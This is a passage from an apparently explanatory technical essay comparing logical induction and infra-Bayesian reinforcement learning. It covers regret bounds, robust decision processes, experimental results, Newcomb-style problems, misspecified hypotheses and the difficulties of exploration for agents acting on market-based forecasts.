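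In the general linear version, a hypothesis is a vector z in a space of dimension Z. It allows a distribution P over outcomes under action a if F(a, z, P) = 0, where F is linear in both z and P and takes values in a space of dimension W. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two regret bounds are

Kosoy: Z² × (1/s + 1) × R × √(WT)

Appel and Kosoy: Z × (1/s + 1) × R × √(WT).

R measures how sensitive the problem is to small errors, and s is the sine of an angle between the allowed set of distributions and the boundary of the set of all distributions. Neither bound depends on the number of arms or outcomes. Appel and Kosoy assume that both numbers are finite, whereas Kosoy also allows infinitely many.

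The new dependence on Z follows from the main theorem. The coefficient is at most proportional to √(WZ) × ε, ignoring a logarithmic factor, and β is proportional to Z. Multiplying the coefficient by T and setting ε = √(β/T) therefore gives a bound proportional to Z × √(WT), again ignoring the logarithm. Ordinary linear bandits also have regret proportional to the dimension. With Z = 20, the improvement lowers the bound by a factor of 20, so the agent needs about 1/400 as many rounds to guarantee a given average reward.

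The constraints in these results are equations. Kosoy found that regret is often poor in bandits where each hypothesis is only an inequality on the expected reward. The agent generally needs to observe more than its reward, such as the number of trips on each road. Kosoy also showed that regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T in some problems where the best arm is better than the others by a clear margin.

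### Decision processes with episodes

In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. In a robust version, the state and action determine only a credal set, and nature chooses a distribution from it at every step.

Appel and Kosoy treat an episode of H steps as a single round. The agent's action is its policy for the episode, and its observation is everything that happens during the episode. With S states, A actions and T episodes, they prove a regret bound of the order of

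H × √(S³AT),

apart from logarithms. This covers every robust process in which the total reward per episode has a limit of about 1.

There are infinitely many robust processes, and estimating among them directly would be too hard, so the proof replaces each one with a much less detailed partial hypothesis. For each step and state, this replacement specifies one recommended action, a value for each possible next state, and a minimum for the expected sum of the reward and the next state's value. It doesn't constrain what any other action does. Every robust process has a replacement that is true whenever the process is, and low regret against the replacement implies low regret against the process. An agent can therefore secure the worst-case value without learning what most actions do.

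The earlier bound, from Tian and colleagues, is of the order of H² × (SAT²)^(1/3). Setting the new bound below the old one and cancelling common factors gives

S^(7/6) × A^(1/6) < H × T^(1/6), or T > S⁷A/H⁶.

This comparison makes the new bound look better than it is, because Tian and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 per step, and therefore up to H per episode. Dividing their bound by H puts both on the same scale, and the condition becomes T > S⁷A. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the threshold rises from 50 episodes to 50 million. At 50 million episodes, both bounds allow a shortfall of about 0.1 per episode, ignoring constants and logarithms.

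The benchmarks also differ, as Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*. In Appel and Kosoy's processes, nature chooses after seeing the agent's action, while in Tian and colleagues' games both sides choose at once. Suppose the agent earns 1 if its choice of heads or tails matches its opponent's, and 0 otherwise. If both choose at once, the agent can secure an average of 1/2 by choosing at random. If the opponent sees the agent's choice first, it can always avoid a match, so the worst-case value is 0. An agent that never wins therefore has no regret by Appel and Kosoy's measure, but a regret of 1/2 per episode by Tian and colleagues' measure. For this reason, Appel and Kosoy's bound doesn't improve on Tian and colleagues' bound for games with simultaneous choices, although Appel and Kosoy present those games as a special case of their own setting.

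In *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) later proved a bound proportional to √T for simultaneous choices. Their benchmark is also stricter, because it takes the worst case only over policies the opponent actually used. If the opponent never changes its policy, the benchmark is the same as the best policy in hindsight.

They also explain why it was hard to improve on T^(2/3) with earlier methods. Those methods estimate the value of each state separately, and the estimates lag behind when the opponent changes. Suppose a two-step game lasts a million episodes, and the loss at the second step is 0 until the last 10,000 episodes, when it is 1 each time. An average over all past episodes never exceeds 0.01, so the estimated losses over those last episodes add up to at most 100, compared with an actual loss of 10,000. Forgetting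 old data faster reduces the lag but makes the estimates noisier. For one algorithm of this type, Liu and colleagues proved that worst-case regret is at least of order T^(2/3).

Neither of the √T algorithms is practical. Appel and Kosoy do not address computational efficiency and leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can match their bound. The algorithm for simultaneous choices keeps a list of candidate value tables that grows exponentially with the number of states. With 20 states in total, 10 steps and 1,000 episodes, the limit on the list's length is about 10^80. The method of Tian and colleagues stores one small table and updates it after each step.

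### Irreversible mistakes

Resets between episodes make these guarantees possible. Of the two buttons described earlier, one gives a reward of 1 every day and the other ends all rewards. In a single run of 1,000 days, an agent cannot guarantee a regret below 500, even if it chooses at random. If each day is a separate episode in which both buttons work again, the agent can try one and choose correctly from then on, so its regret is at most 1.

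The definition of a model includes this condition. The set M(a) is the same in every round, whatever the agent did before, so a mistake in round 5 cannot reduce what a true model guarantees for round 6. Independent episodes that all start the same way satisfy the condition, but full independence is not necessary. For example, people can remember how a robot behaved yesterday and treat it differently today, as long as the model's sets allow both kinds of treatment.

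If damage from one episode carries over to the next, a model that ignores this possibility is false, and the regret bound for that model does not apply. A model that allows for the damage has to include it in every round, even before any damage has occurred, which lowers the worst-case value and weakens the guarantee. Treating the agent's whole life as one long episode doesn't help, because the bound for a single episode is larger than the total reward at stake.

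### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It stores a finite list of measures with constants, updates them by Kosoy and Appel's rule, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expectation. It does not use Estimations to Decisions, so the experiments don't test the regret bounds above.

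The first test used ordinary two-armed bandits, with no credal sets. The agent's choices and regret exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent, as the theory requires.

In the second test, the probability of a reward could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose arm 2, which guarantees a reward probability of at least 0.4. It can lose at most 0.3 per round compared with the better arm, while a Bayesian agent that is certain arm 1 is better can lose up to 0.5. But Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed probabilities would also choose arm 2, so the advantage depends on which Bayesian agent is used for comparison.

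The third test was Newcomb's problem. An opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A second box always contains $1. Taking only the opaque box is better on average if the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, and the agent chose correctly above and below this threshold. It had nothing to learn, because it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start.

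In the fourth test, the agent had to learn which of two arms paid more. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent put ordinary prior weights on which arm paid more, but assumed the worst about whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to risky worlds. One type was greedy and always chose the arm with the highest expected reward. The other used Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true.

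| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for risky worlds | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
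| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesian agents with a badly wrong prior, and the same as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior. But in mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the dangerous arm adds 9.6 to regret on average and each needless pull of the lower-reward arm adds 0.4. If so, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the dangerous arm once in risky worlds, and pulled the lower-reward arm in 99 of 100 rounds in mostly safe worlds.

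The Bayesian agents' hypotheses included both safe and risky worlds, so their failure came from a poor prior weight and not from non-realizability, the paper's main motivation. A less extreme prior might also have prevented the failure. With the losses above, a Bayesian that knows which arm gives more reward should avoid that arm if the probability of a risky world is above 4%. Aryal and colleagues tested only priors of 1% and 99%.

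They measured regret against the best policy for someone who knows the true world, and by this measure the infra-Bayesian agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In the second test, for example, it keeps choosing arm 2 even if arm 1 gives a higher reward every time, though its regret against the worst-case value of 0.4 is zero. The implementation handles only problems without states, with finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses. Even the dangerous arm in the fourth test is not an irreversible trap, because the agent can still choose among the same arms after a catastrophe.

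## Which kinds of misspecification each method handles

Logical induction gives guarantees about prices and infra-Bayesianism gives guarantees about reward, so the same gap in a learner's hypotheses affects them differently.

### Features that no hypothesis describes

Kosoy gives the example of observations numbered 0 to 3 and a partial hypothesis that requires only that the next one be odd. Suppose the true sequence mixes 1s and 3s in an order that no program could produce. A trader that buys "the next observation is odd" pushes the price of that sentence towards $1 without having to predict which odd number comes. An infra-Bayesian agent can use the same hypothesis to choose between two tickets, one that pays 0.6 for any odd number and one that pays 1 for a 3. It takes the first, because the hypothesis doesn't guarantee that a 3 will ever come.

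Kosoy also proved a result about forecasts alone. For any countable list of partial hypotheses, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability one, to every true hypothesis on the list. The convergence applies to forecasts of later observations as well as the next one. In the copied-bits sequence, for example, the forecast probability that a pair 50 places ahead will match also tends to 1.

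The methods differ more when several rules are true at once. Suppose two streams of bits arrive, and in each stream every second bit copies the one before. The agent earns 1 if it guesses the next copy in both streams correctly, and 0 otherwise. One of its hypotheses contains the rule for the first stream and allows any bits in the second, and another does the reverse. Under either hypothesis, every guess has a worst case of 0, so the regret guarantee doesn't ensure any reward, even though the two rules together determine both bits. The agent needs a third hypothesis that contains both rules.

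No single trader in a market has to use both rules, because one can correct the price of the first copy and another the price of the second. If each correct guess is then priced at 99 cents, traders that enforce the laws of probability keep the price of "both guesses are correct" at about 98 cents or more.

With 20 such rules, an infra-Bayesian agent needs about a million combined hypotheses. This requires little extra data, because Appel and Kosoy's regret bound for finite classes depends on the logarithm of the number of models. The problem is computation, because their algorithm must track every model. On AXRP, Kosoy described a logic that might avoid this problem, in which intersecting two credal sets plays the role of "and". She hoped that reasoning in this logic would be easier than in classical logic but said that nobody had proved it.

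### Facts that are too costly to compute

Logical induction was designed for this case, and its guarantees cover relations between facts that nobody can compute in time. Garrabrant and colleagues describe groups of seven sentences of which exactly three are true, though it is hard to tell which. A logical inductor's prices for the seven add up to about $3 long before it can determine whether any of them is true. If the total kept returning to $3.20, a trader could sell one share of each and gain 20 cents whichever three were true.

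"Logical Induction" also has a theorem for pseudorandom sequences in which the frequency of truth never settles. One example is the earlier sequence with blocks of 1, 10, 100 and more sentences, where all the sentences in a block depend on whether the same distant digit of π is even. The theorem considers only patient rules for picking out sentences, which can place no more than a fixed total weight between day n and some later day f(n). Here f(n) = 10n is enough, because each block ends before the day number has grown tenfold. A patient rule therefore gives each block a limited weight, however long the block is. If every patient rule picks out sentences that are true half the time, the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to 50 cents. Nobody has proved that the digits of π are unpredictable in this sense, so the conclusion for π depends on assuming that they are.

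Infra-Bayesianism handles a digit of π less well, because the digit isn't random. The true environment gives "this digit is a 7" a probability of either 0 or 1, so the hypothesis that it has probability 0.1 is false, and the regret bounds don't apply. A credal set that is true in every round has to contain the probabilities 0 and 1 and, because it is convex, every probability between them.

One can instead write a hypothesis about blocks of digits, such as "every 1,000 digits include between 50 and 150 sevens", and treat each block as one round. If this holds for every block the agent sees, always betting against 7 wins at least 850 of every 1,000 bets. But if the agent bets on only 150 digits of its choice, the hypothesis allows all of them to be sevens. Ruling that out requires another constraint for each way of choosing the digits.

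This may matter less than it seems, by an indirect argument. Suppose an efficient agent earned noticeably less on pseudorandom digits than on truly random ones. Running the agent and counting its winnings would then efficiently distinguish the two, which the definition of pseudorandomness rules out. An efficient infra-Bayesian agent should therefore do about as well on either. The argument seems right, but it requires an agent that runs in polynomial time, and Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't guaranteed to.

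Kosoy argued on AXRP that uncertainty about logic and non-realizability are one problem, because both come from the reasoner's limits. She proposed an infra-Bayesian agent whose environment includes a computer on which it can run any program. The agent would learn about mathematics by observing the programs' outputs. In the interview, she gave no theorem for this proposal comparable to those for logical inductors.

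*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) addresses decisions of this kind without credal sets. Its agents face a series of decision problems, which can include bets on digits of π. Roughly, an agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that yield the high rewards they predict. Such agents provably learn to value both random and pseudorandom lotteries at their expected reward. A ticket that pays $1 if an unpredictable digit is a 7 would therefore come to be worth about 10 cents to the agent.

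### Outcomes that depend on the forecast

Suppose a bit, like the self-referential sentence χ described earlier, is 1 exactly when its price on the day it is due is below 50 cents. A forecast below one half makes the bit 1, and any other forecast makes it 0, so the log loss is always at least ln 2, or about 0.693. Forecasting exactly one half achieves this minimum.

Suppose each day brings a new bit that is 1 if the logical inductor prices it below 50 cents and 0 otherwise. The inductor's price for the day's bit converges to 50 cents. If the price were below 49 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy on those days and gain more than 51 cents a share. If it were above 51 cents infinitely often, a trader could sell on those days and gain more than 51 cents a share. The price also can't settle at exactly 50 cents, because every bit would then be 0 and a trader selling one share a day would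 gain 50 cents each time. It must keep falling on both sides of 50 cents, by amounts too small for any efficient trader to act on. If the fraction of 1s converges, it converges to one half.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove the same for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 80 cents, being unexploitable can conflict with being accurate. A forecaster who announces 0.79 every day makes every bit a 1, for a squared error of 0.044. A logical inductor can't stay at 79 cents, because a trader would keep buying a guaranteed dollar for that price. Its price converges to 80 cents, and if the fraction of 1s converges to 80%, its average squared error is 0.16.

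An infra-Bayesian agent can treat the announcement as an action. Suppose it announces a whole number of cents, earns 1 minus the squared error, and has one hypothesis for each possible threshold. The announcement then affects the bit as any action affects its outcome, and an agent with low regret learns to announce 79. By then the agent is nearly certain that the bit will be 1, so the announcement no longer matches its belief.

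Partial hypotheses still help if forecasts are beliefs. Kosoy's convergence theorem holds even when the environment responds to the forecast, provided the environment stays within the credal set. For example, if each bit that depends on the forecast is followed by a copy, the forecaster learns to predict the copy without having to predict the original.

Using the price to choose actions can lead to bad results. Someone who guesses "1" when the price is at least 50 cents and "0" otherwise is wrong every day, although no efficient trader can find a bias in the prices. An infra-Bayesian agent whose hypothesis lets the bit depend on its guess assigns every guess a worst-case reward of 0, so it would accept a sure reward of 0.4 rather than guess.

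### Environments that predict the agent's policy

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, a perfect predictor puts $1 million in an opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave a second, transparent box containing $1,000. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, recommends taking both boxes because the choice can't change what is already inside. Agents that take only the opaque box get $1 million, compared with $1,000 for those that take both.

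An infra-Bayesian agent can represent the predictor with a hypothesis that leaves the prediction open and treats a false prediction as impossible. Kosoy explained on AXRP that one way to do this is to assign infinite reward to any outcome in which the prediction turns out false. The agent never observes such an outcome, so its experience can't contradict the assumption. *Belief functions and decision theory*, an early post in the infra-Bayesian literature, refers to this device as the "Nirvana trick". The agent then compares these rewards:

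| Agent's choice | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box because it excludes false predictions, which doesn't require the worst-case rule. An agent that assumed the best case would also take one box if false predictions were made infinitely bad.

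*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* replaces the infinite reward with a more natural representation of impossibility. Each state of the environment includes the policy that the predictor expects. While the agent's actions match that policy, the problem's probabilities determine what happens next. If an action departs from it, that branch ends and its probability disappears. Losses lie between 0 and 1, and the agent minimizes its worst-case expected loss. The missing probability adds no loss, so a prediction that the agent's action is sure to contradict can't raise the worst-case loss.

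Newcomb's problem doesn't need this machinery. To a learner that plays it repeatedly, it looks like an ordinary environment in which taking one box pays more, and a Bayesian with that hypothesis would learn to take one box. Two other problems from the same post are harder.

In XOR blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost its owner $1 million. A perfect predictor who knows whether there are termites sends a letter demanding $1,000 in only two cases: there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will refuse. An owner who would pay receives the letter whenever there are no termites and loses $10,990 on average, compared with $10,000 for an owner who would refuse.

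Evidential decision theory evaluates each action by the outcomes expected given that action. Everyone who receives the letter and pays turns out to have no termites, so the theory recommends paying. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses to pay. If nature falsely predicts that it would pay, the letter arrives with probability 0.99 and the refusal ends that branch. Only the 1% chance of termites remains, so the agent's expected loss is no greater than if nature had predicted correctly.

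In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays the agent $10,000 if the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. A policy of paying earns $4,950 on average. Agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory refuse once the coin lands heads, because paying then only loses money. The infra-Bayesian agent pays, because it evaluates whole policies.

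Logical induction has no comparable results, because its criterion doesn't specify how to act. One could add a rule that picks the action with the highest expected reward according to prices conditional on that action. If the agent has tried every action often enough, this would probably reproduce evidential decision theory, under which the agent takes one box but pays the blackmailer. Oesterheld and colleagues study their agents in games where the players predict one another. They prove a folk theorem, a type of result showing that repeated play can sustain a wide range of outcomes, so rationality in their sense doesn't by itself select one.

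The infra-Bayesian approach fails on one version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone after seeing that it is full. Even if the agent would do this, Nature can choose the opposite prediction and leave the box empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so nothing contradicts the prediction, and the worst case is $1,000 whatever the agent would have done. Kosoy said on AXRP that the method needs a condition called pseudocausality, which excludes environments where the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero.

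Noise can restore the right answer, because if the box is full with probability ε whatever the prediction, a false prediction always has some chance of being contradicted. If contradictions earn infinite reward, any positive ε is enough. In the version with missing probability, a single episode isn't enough, because a false prediction still causes an expected loss of about 1 − ε. But m false predictions leave only a fraction (1 − ε)^m of the probability, so they can add at most about m × (1 − ε)^m to the total loss. With ε = 0.01, this bound never exceeds 37, however many episodes there are, so the average loss per episode approaches the optimum. Kosoy also suggested making the agent's own actions slightly random, but found this "a little hacky".

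The failure comes from building hypotheses out of single actions and observations. Appel and Kosoy's models can instead treat a whole policy for an episode as one action and assign it any credal set. "This policy finds the large box full" is then an ordinary claim about an action, so their regret bound should cover even the transparent problem, as long as the predictor knows which policy the agent has drawn. However, the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations they cover.

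### Hypotheses that are all slightly false

The infra-Bayesian guarantees so far require a partial hypothesis that is exactly true. To see how a small error affects these guarantees, we can measure the error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Suppose that after every history, and for every action a, the true distribution lies within distance e of the set M(a). Let Mₑ(a) contain every distribution within e of M(a). This larger set is still closed and convex, and the hypothesis Mₑ is true.

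If a reward f lies between 0 and 1, its expected value under a distribution P is

E_P(f) = ∫₀¹ P(f > t) dt.

For two distributions within distance e of each other, the probabilities inside the integral differ by at most e at every t, so the expected rewards also differ by at most e. Enlarging the set therefore lowers the worst case of each action by at most e, and the same is true of the best worst case:

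V(Mₑ) ≥ V(M) − e.

An agent whose regret against Mₑ is R earns an expected total of at least T × V(M) − e × T − R over T rounds.

In the earlier slot-machine example, the old machine pays with probability 0.5, and under model A the new one pays with probability at least 0.8. If the new machine always pays with probability 0.78, then e is 0.02 and the enlarged model guarantees 0.78 a round, so the bound is exact in this case.

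The agent gets this guarantee only if its class includes the enlarged model. Suppose the class has only the original model, and the agent's estimator correctly predicts 0.78. The squared Hellinger distance from A is about 0.0003 per play of the new machine. With 1,000 models and δ = 0.01, the algorithm's limit is about 12.2, so the algorithm discards A after about 40,000 plays. If the only true model left is B, under which the new machine can do anything, the guarantee falls to 0.5. An agent that doesn't know e can include versions of each model for several values of e. The extra models add little to the logarithm in the bound, but the enlarged class may have a larger decision-estimation coefficient, which would slow learning.

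Errors also build up within an episode. An error of 0.01 at each of 10 steps can shift the distribution over whole episodes by up to 0.1. If the total reward per episode is at most 1, the guarantee can fall by 0.1 per episode.

Some existing regret bounds include a linear term for the distance between the environment and the learner's models. Appel and Kosoy object that most of these bounds need a model that is accurate everywhere, while realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions. The term e × T above has the same weakness, since one badly modelled situation can make e close to 1. A partial hypothesis can avoid this by making precise predictions where the approximation holds and leaving everything else open. If the error is at most 0.01 on 95% of days and the other 5% are completely open, the guarantee is at most about 0.06 a day lower than with a model that was right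 every day.

A trader can be slightly wrong without any such adjustment, because it only has to profit on balance. Suppose a trader in a market on the new machine's payouts acts as if the machine pays with probability 0.8. At a price of q, it sizes its bets so that a payout multiplies its wealth by 0.8/q and a failure multiplies it by 0.2/(1 − q). If the true probability is 0.78, the trader's log wealth rises by an average of 0.0150 a day when the price is 70 cents and falls by an average of 0.0009 a day when it is 79 cents. One day at 70 cents makes up for 16 days at 79, so the market can't keep returning to 70 cents once every 17 days forever.

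If the price stays at 79 cents, after 10,000 days the trader typically has about 1/10,000 of its original wealth, too little to have much effect on prices. This does little harm in the example, because 79 cents is closer to the truth than the trader's own estimate. But a trader that combines good bets on one subject with bad bets on another can also go broke, and it then no longer constrains prices on either subject. The market keeps the benefit of the good bets only if another efficient trader makes them separately.

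### How much detail a useful hypothesis needs

Partial hypotheses are meant to spare the agent from describing the whole world, but one sceptic in an online discussion suspected that an infra-Bayesian agent would still need infeasibly detailed hypotheses to work well. For example, suppose a household robot gets a reward of 1 for each cup it puts away. The hypothesis "People may do anything" is true but guarantees no reward, because people could remove every cup. "People interfere with at most one cup in ten" guarantees about 0.9 per cup if the robot handles cups perfectly. However, it is false in a house where someone sometimes clears the kitchen of cups, and each exception the designer adds either lengthens the hypothesis or lowers its guarantee.

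The agent needs only one hypothesis in its prior to be both true and useful, which is a partial answer. But nobody has shown that short, useful hypotheses exist for realistic tasks, and the experiments by Aryal and colleagues were too simple to test whether they do.

Logical induction similarly depends on whether any efficient trader tracks the pattern that matters. This requirement seems easier to meet than infra-Bayesianism's, because a trader can ignore whatever it doesn't bet on, while a useful partial hypothesis has to constrain everything that could ruin the agent's reward.

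| Case | Method | Proved | Only argued | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features no hypothesis describes | Logical induction | Prices learn any pattern that an efficient trader can exploit | The same holds for data that arrive from outside | No guarantee about reward |
| | Infra-Bayesianism | Low regret against every true hypothesis in a learnable class | A special logic could combine rules cheaply | Separate true hypotheses don't combine by themselves |
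| Facts too costly to compute | Logical induction | Prices match the frequencies of pseudorandom sentences | Digits of π are pseudorandom | No computable bound on how long learning takes |
| | Infra-Bayesianism | Nothing specific to this case | Efficient agents do as well as on random digits | "Probability 0.1" is false of a fixed digit |
| Outcomes that depend on the forecast | Logical induction | The price converges to the threshold | – | Guesses based on which side of the threshold the price falls can always be wrong |
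| | Infra-Bayesianism | Regret bounds apply if the forecast is an action | – | No positive guarantee if the bit can always contradict the guess |
| Predictors of the agent's policy | Logical induction | Nothing about which action to take | Conditional prices favour taking one box | Conditional prices favour paying the blackmailer |
| | Infra-Bayesianism | Best policy in Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging | Random actions are a reasonable remedy for the transparent version | Transparent version without noise |
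| Slightly false hypotheses | Logical induction | No efficient trader gains without limit, even if its beliefs are partly wrong | Some efficient trader tracks the relevant pattern | A trader that has lost its budget constrains nothing |
| | Infra-Bayesianism | Enlarging the set costs at most e a round | Useful hypotheses can be short | No guarantee from a false hypothesis without enlargement |

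## Why accurate forecasts do not by themselves give good actions

The usual way to act on a logical inductor's prices is to estimate the expected reward conditional on each available action, then take the action with the highest estimate. If the reward is either 1 or 0, the estimate for an action is

price of "the agent takes this action and gets the reward" / price of "the agent takes this action".

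For rewards between 0 and 1, the market can trade shares that pay the amount of the reward.

Traders correct these estimates through conditional bets. Suppose the estimate for an action is q and a trader thinks it is too low. The trader buys one share of "the agent takes this action and gets the reward" and sells q shares of "the agent takes this action", for a net cost of zero. If the agent takes the action, the trader gains the reward minus q. If the agent does something else, both sentences are false, so the trader neither gains nor loses anything.

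### An arm the agent never tries

Suppose an agent chooses between two arms every day. Arm A always gives a reward of 0.5 and arm B always gives 0.9. The market estimates A's reward correctly but estimates B's at 0.2. The agent therefore always pulls A, and the market refunds every bet conditional on pulling B. A trader that bought shares in B's reward at 0.2 would gain 0.7 per share if the agent pulled B, but the agent never does, so no trader can exploit the wrong price. The agent gets 0.4 less than it could every day. Yet every forecast that anyone can check is accurate, including the forecast that the agent will pull A and get 0.5.

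The logical induction criterion allows this. One can construct a logical inductor in which a single trader starts with most of the wealth and uses it to hold the estimate for B at 0.2. This trader's bets on A are accurate and its bets on B are always refunded, so it never loses the money it needs to hold the estimate there. If the agent had to pull B every day, the trader would lose 70 cents on each share and soon run out. Oesterheld and colleagues credit Garrabrant with pointing out the problem. The construction shows only that the criterion doesn't guarantee good choices. Other logical inductors may still lead to good ones. The problem arises when the agent has to learn from experience what B pays. If it could prove the payoff in advance, prices that respected the proof would also avoid the error.

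The error can easily persist when the agent is unlikely to pull B. Suppose a contract on "the agent pulls B" costs a tenth of a cent. A correct market would charge 0.09 cents for a contract that pays B's payout only if the agent pulls B, while the mistaken market charges 0.02 cents. That difference of 0.07 cents makes the conditional estimate of B's payout wrong by 0.7. *Musings on Exploration*, a post on how such agents should experiment, cites a theorem that errors in conditional estimates grow as the condition becomes less probable.

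A mistaken estimate can persist only if it makes an action look worse than the alternatives, because otherwise the agent takes the action and sees what it pays. If the market's estimate for B were 0.9 and B actually paid 0.2, the agent would pull B, and traders who had bet against it would profit until the estimate fell below 0.5.

An early proposal, Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, changes how the market scores traders. Each trader receives a possible action as an input and predicts what would follow, but the market scores only the predictions for the action the agent took. Benson-Tilsen expected that the scheme would probably still produce "spurious counterfactuals", false beliefs about untaken actions that nothing corrects.

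Bayesian agents have the same problem, even when the truth is among their hypotheses. AIXI is a theoretical agent that combines Solomonoff induction with reinforcement learning, and its prior gives positive weight to every computable environment. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a "dogmatic prior" for AIXI, which gives a high probability to environments that give no further reward if the agent ever departs from some fixed policy. The agent then follows that policy for as long as it expects more than a small reward from it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any bandit arm with a nonzero expected reward. Realizability guarantees good forecasts of what the agent will see, but the agent may never try a better action and see its results.

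### Forced exploration

The simplest remedy is to make the agent try every action. The agent takes any action whose probability falls below some small ε, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated reward. The probability of "the agent pulls B" then can't settle below ε, because the agent would pull B whenever the probability fell that low. With ε = 0.01, the agent pulls B on about 1% of days at first. Traders who know B's reward profit on those days, and the estimate of that reward rises to 0.9. In the long run the agent pulls B on about 99% of days and gets an average reward of 0.896, just short of the best possible 0.9.

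Exploration helps only if the market can't predict it. If traders can predict which days the agent will explore, "the agent pulls B" is almost certainly false on all other days, and the estimates for those days may be as unreliable as before. *Predictable Exploration* raises this objection to easily predicted exploration schedules.

Organizations that pay experts to forecast the result of each option must also sometimes choose an option with a worse forecast. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explains that the experts have the right incentives only if every option has some chance of being chosen. One standard method divides each payment by the probability of the chosen option. If the organization chooses an option that had a 1% chance, an expert who forecast its result receives 100 times the normal payment.

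Exploration can also mislead the agent when the environment responds to what the agent is likely to do. Suppose the agent can take 5 points or 10 points, and receives a bonus of 100 times the market's price for "the agent takes the 5". If the agent takes the 5 on 99% of days, the price is 0.99 and it gets 5 + 99 = 104 points on those days. On the other days it takes the 10 and gets 109, because the market's price didn't reflect the exploration in advance and the bonus is still 99. The agent learns that taking the 10 is better and switches. The price then falls to 0.01, and the agent ends up with about 11 points a day.

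In the Troll Bridge problem, a troll destroys a bridge only if the agent crosses it as an exploration step. Crossing safely gives a reward of 1, staying put gives 0.5, and being on the bridge when it collapses gives 0. An agent that starts out pessimistic about crossing learns about it only from exploration, which always gives 0, so it never crosses deliberately. *Musings on Exploration* calls this test unfair because the troll targets the randomized experiments that any learner needs to learn cause and effect.

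The post's main objection to forced exploration is that some actions are irreversible. Its examples are launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when close to the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. An agent that takes a fatal action with probability 1% each day has a 37% chance of surviving 100 days and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

Exploring less and less often doesn't solve the problem. If the agent explores on day t with probability 1/t, starting on day 2, its chance of not having explored by day N is 1/N, so it eventually takes the fatal action. If the probability is 1/t² instead, the agent has an even chance of never exploring, but it explores only finitely often, and a trader can't make unlimited profit from finitely many settled bets. The criterion can therefore rule out an error about an action only if the agent keeps trying that action forever,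 and an agent that does this is certain to make a fatal mistake.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents whose expected future reward approaches the best available from their current position in every computable environment. They proved that if the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, then for any event, such an agent either causes the event or eventually loses the ability to cause it. In particular, the agent is either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning it stops having recognizable opportunities to destroy itself. Roughly, this is because the agent can't rule out that some untried course of action leads to near-maximal reward, so it has to try everything infinitely often. An agent caught in a trap still counts as optimal, because even the best policy does badly from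 there.

Their alternative is an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor explore for it. It defers more often when it expects to learn more by deferring. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. In a simple simulated environment with traps, it did better than both its mentor and the earlier agents. But this guarantee is much weaker than optimality, and someone has to provide a mentor who avoids the traps.

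### Exploring for the value of information

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski rejects forced exploration because an agent with a button that destroys the world would eventually press it. He proposes that the agent explore only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by exploring.

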